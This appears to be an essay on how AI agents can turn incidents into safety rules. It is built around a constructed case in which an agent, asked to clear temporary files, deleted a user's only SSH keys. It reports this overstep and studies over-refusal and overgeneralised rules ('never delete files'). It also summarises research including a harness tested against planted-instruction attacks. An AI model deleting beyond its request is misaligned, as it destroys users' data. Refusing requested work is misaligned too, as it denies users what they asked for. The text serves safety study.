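| Detail | Harmful deletions with it (of 4) | Harmless deletions with it (of 4) | Bits about the outcome | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the temporary directory | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No backup | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| On a Friday | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

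Before looking at any detail, a reader of the log faces an even chance of harm, which is one bit of uncertainty. The directory removes all of it. The backup helps a little. Three of the four deletions without a backup did harm, and so did one of the four with a backup, so either way the reader is left with odds of three to one. The uncertainty that remains is

$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4}-\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4}\approx 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

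which means that the backup supplied 0.19. The day of the week supplies nothing, since half the Friday deletions did harm and so did half the others.

The note "outside the temporary directory, on a Friday" holds one bit about the outcome and one bit of excess detail. Deleting "on a Friday" removes only the excess, so it is a proper consolidation step. Deleting the directory instead would leave only the day, which doesn't help predict the outcome.

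This result depends on the log including harmless deletions. Without them, the log would contain only four deletions, all harmful. The outcome would not vary, so no detail could reduce uncertainty about it, and every detail, including the directory, would score zero. A blank memory would then meet both conditions perfectly. The shortest summary of the four deletions would be that deletions do harm, which becomes "never delete files" when written as an instruction. An overgeneralized rule can therefore be the correct result of compressing a log that contains only incidents.

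A language model doesn't need to see a Friday when nothing went wrong to know that the day didn't cause the keys to be deleted. This is an advantage over the learners in these theories. But the model got this knowledge from other cases in its training text, and it can't learn from that text that Dana's backup skips hidden folders. The agent that deleted the keys also had plenty of general knowledge, and used it to conclude that an old hidden folder was a leftover.

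The investigation of the January 1986 Challenger disaster shows what comparison cases can reveal. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers briefed NASA headquarters in August 1985 on every earlier case of O-ring erosion. They concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly as long as the joints met three requirements. None of these concerned temperature, although Brian Russell of Thiokol, which made the boosters, had reported ten days before the briefing that the seals' resilience depended on it. The commission's report prints two plots of the damage against temperature. The first includes only the flights with damage, which took place in both cool and warm weather. The second adds the flights without damage, all in fairly warm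 weather, which makes the danger of cold much easier to see.

Harmless comparison cases are especially valuable when there has been only one incident. Suppose Dana's transcript contains 100 irrelevant details, each of which also appears in half of all ordinary runs. If a harmless run shares a detail with the incident, that detail isn't enough to cause harm by itself. The first harmless run rules out about 50 of the 100 details in this way, a second rules out about half of the rest, and after five runs only about three remain. An agent that works every day produces many harmless runs, so these comparisons don't require another incident. The runs most like the incident are the most useful, since they share the most details with it.

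Some runs only look harmless. If Dana had gone on holiday that Friday, the log would have shown a successful clean-up for two weeks.

### Causes that do harm only together

Ruling out details one at a time can also rule out the ones that caused the harm. Suppose an agent sometimes reads credentials and sometimes calls an outside server, and harm follows only when it does both, because the credentials then leak. If the four combinations are equally likely, the probability of harm is one in four, and the uncertainty about whether it occurs is 0.81 bits.

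If the agent did not read credentials, harm is ruled out. If it did, the chance of harm is even, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average, knowing this detail leaves half a bit of the original 0.81, so it supplies 0.31 bits. By symmetry, knowing whether the agent called the server also supplies 0.31 bits. Knowing both details supplies all 0.81 bits, which is more than the 0.62 their separate scores add up to, because part of the information is available only when both are known.

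A model with room for one detail might write "never read credentials". The agent could then no longer log in to the company's own server, and half of the actions the rule blocked would have been harmless. The elimination method does even worse. It eliminates reading credentials because the agent did so in one harmless run, and calling a server because the agent did so in another, which leaves no details for a rule.

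Sometimes the separate scores are zero. Suppose an agent has to change a password both on a database and in the program that uses it. The program keeps working if the agent makes both changes or neither, but making only one locks it out. If all four combinations are equally likely, knowing whether one particular change was made doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing about both is enough to predict it with certainty. A rule about this hazard is worthless unless it mentions both changes.

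A model has to consider combinations of details as well as single details. The work grows quickly, because 100 details form 4,950 pairs. There are also many more chances for a combination to fit the incidents by coincidence.

### Learning the noise

Even a single irrelevant detail can separate harmful deletions from harmless ones by coincidence. Suppose such a detail has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each of the eight deletions. The chance that it appears in all the harmful deletions and none of the harmless ones, or the reverse, is 2 in $2^8$, or 1 in 128. With 100 such details, all independent of each other, there is a 54% chance that at least one separates the two groups perfectly. With 16 deletions, half of them harmful, that chance drops to about 0.3%.

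A learner that picks up such coincidences is overfitting, which means it explains its past cases very well but does badly on new ones. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that memory consolidation can cause overfitting, and that a brain should therefore limit consolidation.

Their computer model has three parts. The teacher stands for the environment. It turns 100 input numbers into one output by a fixed rule and adds random noise:

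$$y=\bar{w}x+\text{noise}$$

The student, which stands for the neocortex, starts with all its weights at zero and gradually adjusts them to predict the teacher's output. The notebook, which stands for the hippocampus, stores each of 100 examples after a single exposure and then replays them repeatedly to the student.

When the teacher was free of noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions for new inputs. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, more replay improved the predictions for a while and then made them worse, because the student started to learn the noise in its 100 examples. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, replay could make the predictions worse almost from the start. Overfitting was worst when the student had about as many examples as weights to adjust.

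Sun and colleagues propose that consolidation stops when more of it would make predictions worse. The student then reproduces past examples imperfectly, but the notebook still holds all of them. One way to find the stopping point is to withhold about a tenth of the examples from the student and stop when its errors on those begin to rise. Sun and colleagues doubt that a brain does exactly this, but a developer could have a model write a rule from most of the cases and then test the rule on the rest.

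When there is only one incident, there are no others to hold back for testing the rule. A one-off event can still move from the notebook into general knowledge, because in Sun and colleagues' theory this depends on how predictable a relationship is, not how often it has come up. They give the example of Paris being the capital of France, which is arbitrary but perfectly reliable. They expect an ideal learner to consolidate frequent misinformation less than "rare gems from a wise source", although a brain that used frequency as a shortcut would get this wrong.

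By that standard, the lesson of Dana's Friday should become a rule. Destroying the only copy of a key always locks its owner out, and anyone who understands keys can see this from one case. By contrast, the agent's belief that old hidden folders are leftovers could have been right dozens of times before and still be unreliable.

It is hard to tell which details reliably predict harm when the event has happened only once. Unlike a mouse, a software developer can safely recreate the event and vary it. The developer can set up a throwaway account with worthless keys and repeat the deletion on a Tuesday, then with a backup, then in a different folder. Each repetition changes one detail without causing real damage. The developer can also use these tests to produce the missing harmless cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

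Sun and colleagues also found that inputs the student can't observe have the same effect as noise. If transcripts never mention backups, two deletions that look identical may end differently, and the harm will seem random. Their theory would then imply that the agent shouldn't draw a general lesson, even though the cause is simple and would be visible if the transcripts recorded backups.

The theory rests on mathematics and simulations, mostly with very simple networks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable real experiences are. They suggest that badly regulated consolidation might contribute to PTSD but haven't tested this.

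### Waiting for the event to happen again

*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2024) describes how a brain might judge reliability by waiting for an event to recur. In the model, every event changes a short-term memory, but long-term memory learns from the event only if the short-term memory already recalls it strongly enough. The strength of recall is the overlap $r=w\cdot w^*$ between the current state of the short-term connections, $w$, and the pattern of changes that the event calls for, $w^*$. Long-term memory learns when $r$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.

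An event passes through the gate into long-term memory when it matches traces of its earlier occurrences, so an event that happens only once usually fades. In simulations, one pattern recurred at a quarter of the time steps, among random patterns that never repeated. Long-term memory stored the recurring pattern far more clearly with the gate than without it. There is some evidence for such a gate in fruit flies, which form a long-term memory of a smell paired with an outcome only after repeated exposure.

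The gate sometimes filters out events that matter. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar accept this because a reliable event will recur, so missing it once only delays learning. With safety incidents, that delay means another incident has to happen before the agent can learn from it.

The length of the wait depends on how long the agent keeps its short-term memories. Suppose an agent keeps its notes for 30 days and writes a rule only when a new incident matches a note. If a kind of incident happens at random about once a year, the agent will still have an earlier note for only 8% of its recurrences. Dana would lose the keys about 13 more times, on average, before the agent wrote the rule.

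The same gate can be too easy to pass when events come in bursts. An agent that retries a failing command 20 times in a minute generates many recurrences with a single cause. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also consider a gate that opens only for events that recur after an intermediate delay, which would filter out most of these repeats.

They acknowledge that a sufficiently important event belongs in long-term memory even if it happens only once, but their model leaves this out. Current AI agents have the same gap. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes current systems as either storing everything or compressing so hard that they lose "rare but vital facts". It leaves open how to judge a memory's importance without foresight and how to guarantee that safety-critical records survive consolidation. The survey suggests keeping new memories on probation until they pass checks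 for accuracy, duplication and importance. That could work for incidents if severity alone were enough to pass the importance check.

Recurrence is still informative, as long as the agent doesn't have to wait for it before writing a rule. A developer could have the agent write a narrow rule after the first serious incident and use later cases to decide how far to extend it. For a preference, such as how Dana likes code formatted, waiting for a second occurrence makes more sense because a mistake would do little harm.

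### When one error costs more than another

Measuring details in bits has a related weakness, because bits don't measure how much harm an error does. Suppose that only one deletion in 1,000 does harm, and that a single detail identifies it perfectly. Because almost every deletion is harmless, the uncertainty about the outcome is only about 0.011 bits, and the detail can't supply more than that. If a developer set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the second condition at 0.02 bits, a proper consolidation step could discard the only detail that identifies the harmful deletions.

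Fountas and colleagues say their account doesn't cover emotionally charged memories, which may keep vivid details by a separate route through the amygdala. These memories are the biological case closest to a severe incident.

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory about how much a compressed record can leave out, handles costs better. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply it to the memory of language models. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to choose a way of compressing, $f$, that solves

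$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(u(f(h),Q),\,Y\big)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \text{size of } f(h)\le B.$$

The history $h$ is everything that has happened, and $f(h)$ is the compressed memory, which must fit into a budget $B$. Later a query $Q$ arrives, and the agent uses the memory to produce a response, $u(f(h),Q)$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad that response is when the right one was $Y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. Different mistakes can have different losses, so a developer can count a lost key as 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary question.

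Costs can change which details are worth the space. Return to the eight deletions, and suppose that a rule can mention only the backup.

| What the rule blocks | Harmful deletions allowed | Harmless deletions blocked | Total cost if a harm costs 1 | Total cost if a harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Everything | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deletions without a backup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

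Suppose blocking a harmless deletion counts as a loss of 1. If allowing a harmful deletion also counts as 1, checking for a backup halves the total loss. If it counts as 10, the rule does better to ignore the backup and block every deletion, because one harmful deletion in the table did have a backup. Knowing whether a backup exists provides 0.19 bits of information in both cases, but it improves the decision only when the loss from a harmful deletion is between 1/3 and 3. A rule that checked the directory would have a total loss of zero in either case. Finding the detail that fully separates harmful deletions from safe ones therefore matters more when the stakes are high, because a partly reliable substitute is then less useful.

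A similar issue arises when the budget has room for only one more note. Suppose one note would save a minute 200 times a year by reminding the agent of the right option for a command. Another would prevent a deletion that happens once in five years and loses 40 hours of work. The first would prevent 1,000 times as many errors, but the second would save more than twice as much time, 480 minutes a year against 200.

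Colaco and Lahjouji point out that systems trained to manage their own memory learn to do well on average, which hides failures on unusual queries. Someone has to tell the system how serious each kind of failure is, and the figures for rare disasters will mostly be guesses. Even a rough guess is usually better than treating every error as equally serious, which is also a guess.

### Details that nobody knew would matter

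Probably the most serious weakness of all these methods is that they assume whoever writes the rule knows which outcomes to predict. For the eight deletions, the outcome is clearly whether harm occurred. But months after losing the keys, Dana might ask the agent to wipe the laptop and restore everything from last night's backup. The most important fact from the old incident would then be that the backup skips hidden folders. A rule such as "never delete a hidden folder without looking inside" doesn't need that fact, so a model that kept only what the rule needed would have dropped it.

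Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that a memory written before the later query is known has an effective budget of roughly $B-H(Q)$, where $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty about the query in bits. This estimate can be far too optimistic. Suppose an incident has 16 unrelated yes-or-no details, each as likely to be true as false, and a later decision will depend on one of them. An agent that knew which one could store a single bit, but one that didn't know would have to store all 16 to be sure of answering correctly. Not knowing the query therefore requires 15 extra bits, although $H(Q)$ is only 4.

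Experimental evidence suggests that choosing what to remember without knowing the question makes an agent's answers substantially less accurate. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps an archive of everything it has observed and assembles a fresh memory from it for each question. When the question was hidden from the model that assembled the memory, accuracy fell by 11.5 to 18 percentage points on three sets of questions about conversations and changing facts. The test covered 264 questions and a single model, and none of the questions concerned safety.

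The best reply to the objection is to keep the original episode alongside the rule. The rule can then leave out almost everything, because the details can still be looked up. Both theories of the brain are consistent with this. In Sun and colleagues' model, the notebook keeps its examples after the student stops learning. Fountas and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may keep details that the neocortex drops, though the mouse experiments described earlier suggest that hippocampal traces change too. For software, Colaco and Lahjouji recommend never permanently discarding anything that would be hard to reconstruct. They would keep raw episodes in cheap storage and write general lessons only from what proves reusable.

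In a small test of the idea, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document containing 12 facts and periodically had to compress its notes. One version replaced its notes with a summary each time. The other kept all the text in an archive and looked up the relevant passages when asked a question. The archive version recalled about 95% of the facts, compared with between 33% and 56% for the summary version.

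The comparison favors the archive in two ways. The archive kept the whole document, so the result shows what is lost by discarding text, but not which method makes better use of limited space. The questions also told the system what to look for. Dana's request for a restore doesn't mention SSH keys, so the agent would have to think of searching for old incidents that involved the backup.

Showing the agent the whole archive isn't a good solution either. In another variation, Li and Li left outdated facts in view alongside their replacements, and accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points, more than when they hid the question. A link from each rule to the episodes behind it would let the agent look up details only when it needs them.

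Full records also have drawbacks. The transcript of an incident may contain passwords or private messages that a user may want deleted. *HEAMS* (2026) describes MilaMem, a prototype that keeps a raw log of everything it receives beside a searchable memory. When a user asks it to forget something, it hides the matching memories from search but leaves them in the log. This helps with investigating an incident, but most people would take "forget" to mean "delete".

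An archive's usefulness also depends on what is recorded in it. *Always-On Agents* finds that agent systems record many raw episodes but seldom include the metadata that a later audit or rollback would need.

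## Recording the incident and writing the rule's limits

Dana's transcript would show every command the agent ran, but not what was in the folder or that it had no backup. Whoever writes up the incident has to add these facts. Software has to record some of them before the agent acts, because the deletion destroys the evidence.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers should keep for investigators. It adopts the idea, from aviation and other industries, that an accident has a chain of causes. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these causes apart, investigators need complete logs of the model's inputs,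 outputs and reasoning, and the exact versions of the model and software. They also need to know how the agent gained access to each tool, and what state the tool was in before, during and after its use.

A record of Dana's Friday along these lines might look like this. The comparison case is a new part of the constructed example.

| What to record | Dana's incident |
|---|---|
| Action | Deleted `/home/dana/.ssh` and everything in it |
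| State before the action | The folder held SSH keys. Nobody had changed it for a year, but Dana had used the keys that morning. No backup existed. |
| Authority | Dana asked the agent to clear out temporary files |
| Permissions | Everything Dana's own account could do, with no sandbox |
| Agent's stated reason | An uninstalled program had left the folder behind |
| Harm | Permanent loss of the keys, and no access to the company's servers until Monday |
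| Suspected cause | The agent inferred from the folder's age that nobody needed it, without looking inside or checking for a copy |
| Harmless comparison case | A month earlier, the agent looked inside `.oldeditor`, another hidden folder unchanged for a year, found only cached files, and deleted it. Nothing broke. |

The comparison case is included because you can't tell from a log of harm alone which details matter, as the eight deletions showed. Here it shows that the folder's age and hidden name were not enough to cause harm.

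The state before the action is probably the easiest entry to lose. A list of file names, saved just before the deletion, would be enough to show that the folder held keys. It shouldn't include the keys themselves, since storing them in a log would create a new hazard. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts about security incidents involving agents, also warns that reports can leak data. It recommends recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. If Dana's agent had read an old note saying that hidden folders are usually leftovers, someone would need to find that note, or the agent would read it again on its next run.

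Authority and permissions need separate entries because the agent was able to delete far more than Dana had asked it to. If the record listed only the permissions, the deletion would look legitimate. Dana's request shows that it wasn't, but the permissions still need recording because they show that nothing prevented it. Public reports often omit permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents but left tool privileges out of its analysis because too few of the sources covered them.

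The agent's stated reason also differs from the suspected cause. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. A developer could test the explanation by giving a copy of the folder a recent date and checking whether the agent still deletes it. The right rule also depends on the kind of error. Dana's agent drew a conclusion from too little information, which is an error of understanding. The agent that set a variable incorrectly and then deleted `$HOME` made an error of execution. A rule about looking inside folders addresses the first error, but the second calls for checking which path a command will act on.

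Blank entries in an incident record can mislead whoever writes the rule. "No backup existed" and "nobody checked for a backup" support different rules, and a model given neither may treat backups as irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't establish it, and they keep a supporting quotation for each event. They also separate real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. Their catalog has 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. Developers can learn as much from near misses as from accidents, but near misses rarely seem to become public, so developers will mostly have to find them in their own logs.

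Logs also have to last until somebody notices the harm. Dana noticed within days, but someone might not miss a deleted folder of tax documents until spring. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the logging provisions of the EU's AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months and don't specify what to record about tool calls or memory writes.

All this guidance rests on experience in other industries and on expert judgment. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether fuller records lead to better rules, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages.

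### Finding the step at fault

A label such as "unsafe" usually applies to a whole run, which may contain hundreds of steps. Dana's agent listed the hidden folders before it deleted one. If a model is told only that the run ended badly, the rules "don't list hidden folders" and "don't delete a folder without looking inside" fit the label equally well.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16, when it misread the table and left out the film *Demon Slayer*. The failure became visible at step 19, when the system gave the wrong total.

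Language models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure when they judge a whole run at once. On 184 failed runs with known errors, three models identified the exact step in only 15% to 18% of cases, though they came within three steps in 61% to 73%. Deng and colleagues propose a method that first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through that map. It found the exact step in up to 52.7% of cases. On a newer set of runs it reached 80.3%, but judging the whole run at once also worked about 70% of the time, perhaps because the set's makers had planted the errors.

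These were failures to complete tasks, not safety incidents, but they suggest that a model asked for a lesson will often blame the wrong step. Better diagnosis also led to better lessons. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that writes reusable skills for agents, the system's accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

Even a person might struggle to name the decisive error in Dana's case. It could be looking for files outside `/tmp`, which went beyond the request, or concluding that `.ssh` was a leftover. Correcting either would have saved the keys. The first diagnosis leads to the rule "delete only inside the temporary directory", and the second to "find out what a folder is before deleting it". *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous for reasons like this.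 The missing backup isn't a step, so a method that looks only for the faulty step can't find it.

### Storing blocked and allowed cases together

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds a rule's limits into the rule's format. Its system edits an agent's harness, the software around the model that controls its instructions, memory and tools. Each entry in the harness's safety memory describes a harmful behavior and a similar harmless one, and lists cases to block and cases to allow, with references to the runs they came from. The harness also has a system prompt, a bank of rules with a field for harmless exceptions, and a tool-use policy.

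In each round, the agent attempts 15 tasks, both normally and under five kinds of attack, such as instructions planted in the material it reads. A second model, GPT-5.5, diagnoses the failures and proposes edits to whichever part of the harness seems responsible. The system keeps the edits only if safety improves and the agent completes at least as many tasks as before. Over 20 rounds, it accepted five sets of edits. The system adds a lesson to its safety memory only if the problem persists for two rounds or comes back after a repair, so an event like Dana's would at first lead only to edits outside that memory.

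Qu and colleagues then tested the harness on 185 other tasks. Attack success is the share of attacks that work. Utility under attack is the share of tasks the agent completes despite an attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks, with no attacker, in which the agent behaves unsafely.

| Version of the harness | Attack success | Utility under attack | Unsafe behavior without an attack |
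|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 34.6% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| Before learning | 8.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| After learning | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |
| After learning, but with the original safety memory | 7.7% | 40.7% | 26.4% |

Nobody attacked Dana's agent, so the last column is the most relevant. Replacing the learned safety memory with the original one removed all of the improvement in that column. It also worsened results on all three measures more than replacing any of the other three components did.

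However, the swap removed entire entries, so it doesn't show that pairing blocked cases with allowed ones made the difference. Testing that would require a memory with the same blocked cases and no allowed ones. GPT-5.5 also judged the results of its own edits, so it might have missed the same problems when editing and when judging. The harm score did fall from 19.8% to 9.8% on a separate benchmark of harmful requests with GPT-4o as the judge, which is somewhat reassuring.

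Paired cases can produce a precise boundary in the wrong place if one of the cases is mislabeled. In one example, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and it searched the app store and tried to install one. The evaluation labeled the attempt unsafe, so the system learned to allow recommendations and block installations. Many users would call that over-refusal, since installing the app is what the user asked for.

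### Repairing a rule from its mistakes

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start with rules that experts have written and change them when they go wrong. Their rules combine yes-or-no properties of an action, such as whether it runs a destructive command. AutoSpec repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on traces (records of past runs) that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It collects the false alarms, which are safe traces that a rule flagged, and the misses, which are unsafe traces that no rule flagged.
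2. It looks for the smallest combination of properties that separates the misses from the false alarms, using a technique called inductive logic programming.
3. It turns the result into possible edits, which can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition, or add a new branch to the rule.
4. It tests the edits on all the labeled traces and keeps the best one if it improves the rules.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about deleting files. The first version flags every destructive command $e$:

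$$r_0(e)=\text{destructive}(e)$$

This causes false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

$$r_1(e)=\text{destructive}(e)\land\neg\,\text{temporary}(e)$$

The new rule flags a command that is destructive and doesn't target a temporary file. But it misses deletions that use `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that removes a whole folder, so AutoSpec adds a branch:

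$$r_2(e)=r_1(e)\lor\text{rmtree}(e)$$

The exception for temporary files doesn't apply to the new branch, so an agent that clears a temporary folder with `shutil.rmtree` would set off the alarm again. Another round could fix this, but only if the labeled traces include such a case.

"Destructive and not temporary" is also a formal version of "delete only inside the temporary directory", with the same weaknesses. AutoSpec can add further exceptions only from its list of 16 to 24 properties for each type of agent. If none of these properties describes whether a backup exists, AutoSpec can't make the rule depend on that. Ma and colleagues point out that the mistakes that remain at the end show where the list needs a new property.

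AutoSpec was tested on 291 traces, 191 from agents running code and 100 from simulated household robots. The experts' rules were too broad for code, with 31 false alarms and one miss, and too narrow for robots, with no false alarms but 35 misses among 52 unsafe traces. With AutoSpec, there were two false alarms and no misses for code, and four false alarms and three misses for robots.

Ma and colleagues describe these as results on traces kept out of the learning process. But the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, so they can't come only from unseen cases. In a separate, more informative test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was tested on the other 30%. The test used F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that were unsafe with the share of unsafe traces that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. AutoSpec scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots,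 so the repaired rules held up reasonably well on new cases.

The harmless code traces may have been unusually easy to classify, though, because a language model generated them with instructions to avoid triggering the security properties that AutoSpec uses to build its rules. Real harmless deletions often share such properties with harmful ones, as deleting `.oldeditor` does with deleting `.ssh`.

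The labels also apply to whole traces, so a rule gets credit for flagging an unsafe trace even when the step that triggered it was harmless. This hardly matters for the code traces, which average 1.4 events, but it matters more for the robot traces, which average 5.1, and could matter a great deal for an agent that runs for hours.

### Learning from harmful cases alone

*Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences* (Zhao, Du and An, 2026, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR) describes a robot memory that uses simpler records. It stores each violation as a command, a scene, a harm and a time. Across 200 interactions, the system condensed 78 episodes into 12 rules, each with a pattern, a response and a confidence score. One rule, "block any command to push something fragile", had a confidence of 0.92. When the robot was told to push a glass vase, the system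 blocked the command and the robot drove around the vase instead.

With this memory, the safety rate was 94%, the robot completed 97% of its tasks, and 3% of the system's interventions or decisions were false positives. With fixed rules, the figures were 78%, 89% and 11%. With no safety layer, the robot completed 98% of its tasks, but the safety rate was only 52%.

The test used only one type of robot, 50 scenarios and ten initial violations. If the false positive rates are shares of all 50 scenarios, the difference between 11% and 3% is four scenarios. The rule format also has no place for exceptions. The robot can't infer from a confidence of 0.92 that it may gently push a well-wrapped parcel marked "fragile". The low rate of false positives is encouraging, but a test with many harmless pushes of fragile objects would better show whether 12 such rules are too broad.

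### Keeping the evidence within reach

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how stored lessons cause agents to fail. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model attributed 184 of these failures (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed. Of the 184, the item was wrong in 70 cases and sound but not applicable to the task in 41. The agent misused a valid item in 45 cases and overlooked a better one in 28.

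One of the items that didn't apply was a lesson about answering people who ask for information by text message. On a later task, a contact asked for an Amazon order and a payment request, but not for a reply. The agent followed the lesson and sent a confirmation, which made it fail the task. The lesson was fine for the tasks it came from, but it had become too general.

The WikiTrace system stores each lesson with a note on when it applies and when it doesn't. Each lesson links to the full transcript of the original run and to a summary that lists the run's key decisions, with the observation that supports each one. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run. WikiTrace never merges or rewrites lessons, which avoids the errors that repeated updates can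 introduce but makes the prompt longer as the memory grows.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. Most of the gain came from the lessons, which already included their limits. The links mainly prevented mistakes. With them, the number of failures caused by lessons that were wrong or didn't apply fell from 26 to 13. Among tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, because agents don't perform the same way every time.

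In two of the test environments, a memory of lessons from only failed runs did better than one from only successful runs, unlike in Anthropic's test with database questions. But without the links, the memory from failed runs also caused the most failures on tasks that the agent could otherwise solve.

These results measure task success, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to incidents. The links helped most when the agent opened them after running into a problem. It then led an agent that had only the lessons by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong. An agent that deletes `.ssh` runs into no problem, because the command succeeds. The agent would have to open the source before taking an action that nobody can undo.

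### Twelve tidy rules or 191

Limits, examples and links take up space, so a short list of clean rules is tempting. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports IBM's trial of such a list. The study measured task success, not safety. Its agents used simulated email, shopping, payment and other apps, and the main test had 168 tasks.

The model DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted 290 short lessons from 147 of its own runs. The researchers first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules and got 12, which read well. The agent completed 82.7% of the tasks with these rules in its prompt, up 2.9 points from a baseline of 79.8%. The researchers then merged only lessons that amounted to the same instruction, which left 191 rules. The agent completed 89.3% of the tasks with all of these, up 9.5 points from the same baseline. Of the 191 rules, 144 were each based on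 a single lesson.

These one-off lessons probably helped, but they seem to account for less of the value than Jayaram and colleagues conclude, which is most of it. The 47 rules that rested on at least two lessons gave a gain of 5.9 points by themselves, and adding the other 144 contributed about 3.6 points, or six tasks. The researchers treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise. Much of the damage in the short list must have come from compressing the repeated lessons too far.

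A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer rules. It completed 39.9% of the tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its rules, and 55.4% with about 29 rules selected for each task. The last figure is an average of two runs and amounts to about seven more tasks than with the full set. The researchers compared these options on the test tasks themselves, which tends to overstate the best option's score. In a later experiment with a different agent design, the stronger model GLM-5.3-Flash again benefited from its full set of 164 rules and hardly at all from a subset of 29.

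A rule from a rare incident may be left out when the agent needs it. IBM's software always included rules with a support count of at least three, then added others whose original task resembled the current one. A rule from Dana's Friday incident would have a support count of one. The agent would see it during another disk clean-up, but perhaps not while moving Dana's files to a new laptop, when the agent could delete the same folder.

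A high support count doesn't make a rule correct, either. Many of the apps return long lists one page at a time, and the agent had repeatedly derived the rule "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". This works only if the agent knows the limit. On one task it assumed a limit of 20, but the default was five. The first page contained five items, so the agent concluded it had reached the end and missed the later pages. It had passed this task when run without memory.

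The researchers rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until it received an empty page. The agent then passed. The original rule didn't state the conditions under which it applied. Counting more lessons couldn't supply those conditions, because every run could have relied on the same unstated assumption.

IBM also lost provenance, the link from a rule back to the episodes behind it, without noticing at first. When an early version of the software merged lessons, it rebuilt each rule's accompanying data from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded everything else, including the support count. A separate bug counted a lesson twice if the model mentioned it twice during a merge. The software now checks that the support counts add up to the number of original lessons.

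That check is useful, but it wouldn't detect a lost exception. A merge could shorten "don't delete hidden folders without looking inside" to "don't delete hidden folders" and leave every count correct. A developer could catch this by making exceptions a required field and testing the merged rule on the stored harmless cases. Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't let such a system run unattended without some signal of whether its rules are correct or out of date.

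### A rule for the SSH keys

The template below keeps the instruction short enough to read before every deletion. It puts the rule's limits and evidence in separate fields, so that software can check whether a merge has removed them. It also distinguishes cases that somebody has observed from cases that only seem safe. The support count is one because the harmless deletion of `.oldeditor` helps to set the rule's limits but isn't a second incident.

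| Field | Entry for Dana's incident |
|---|---|
| Rule | Before deleting a folder outside `/tmp`, find out what it contains and whether a copy exists. If the contents are irreplaceable or their purpose is unclear, ask the user. |
| Applies when | The deletion is permanent and the user has not specifically asked for that folder to go |
| Does not apply when | The agent created the folder during the same task and it contains only files that the agent can recreate |
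| Misleading signs | A hidden name or an old modification date does not show that a folder is unused |
| Case to block | Deleting `.ssh`, which held the only copy of keys in daily use |
| Observed harmless case | Deleting `.oldeditor` after looking inside and finding only cached files |
| Expected harmless case, not yet tested | Deleting old build output after confirming that the project can generate it again |
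| Known gaps | Valuable files inside `/tmp`, and commands that act on the wrong path because of a badly set variable |
| Suspected cause | The agent treated the folder's age as proof that nobody needed it. This rests on its stated reason, and nobody has repeated the run with a newer date. |
| Severity | Permanent loss of the keys and a weekend without access to the company's servers |
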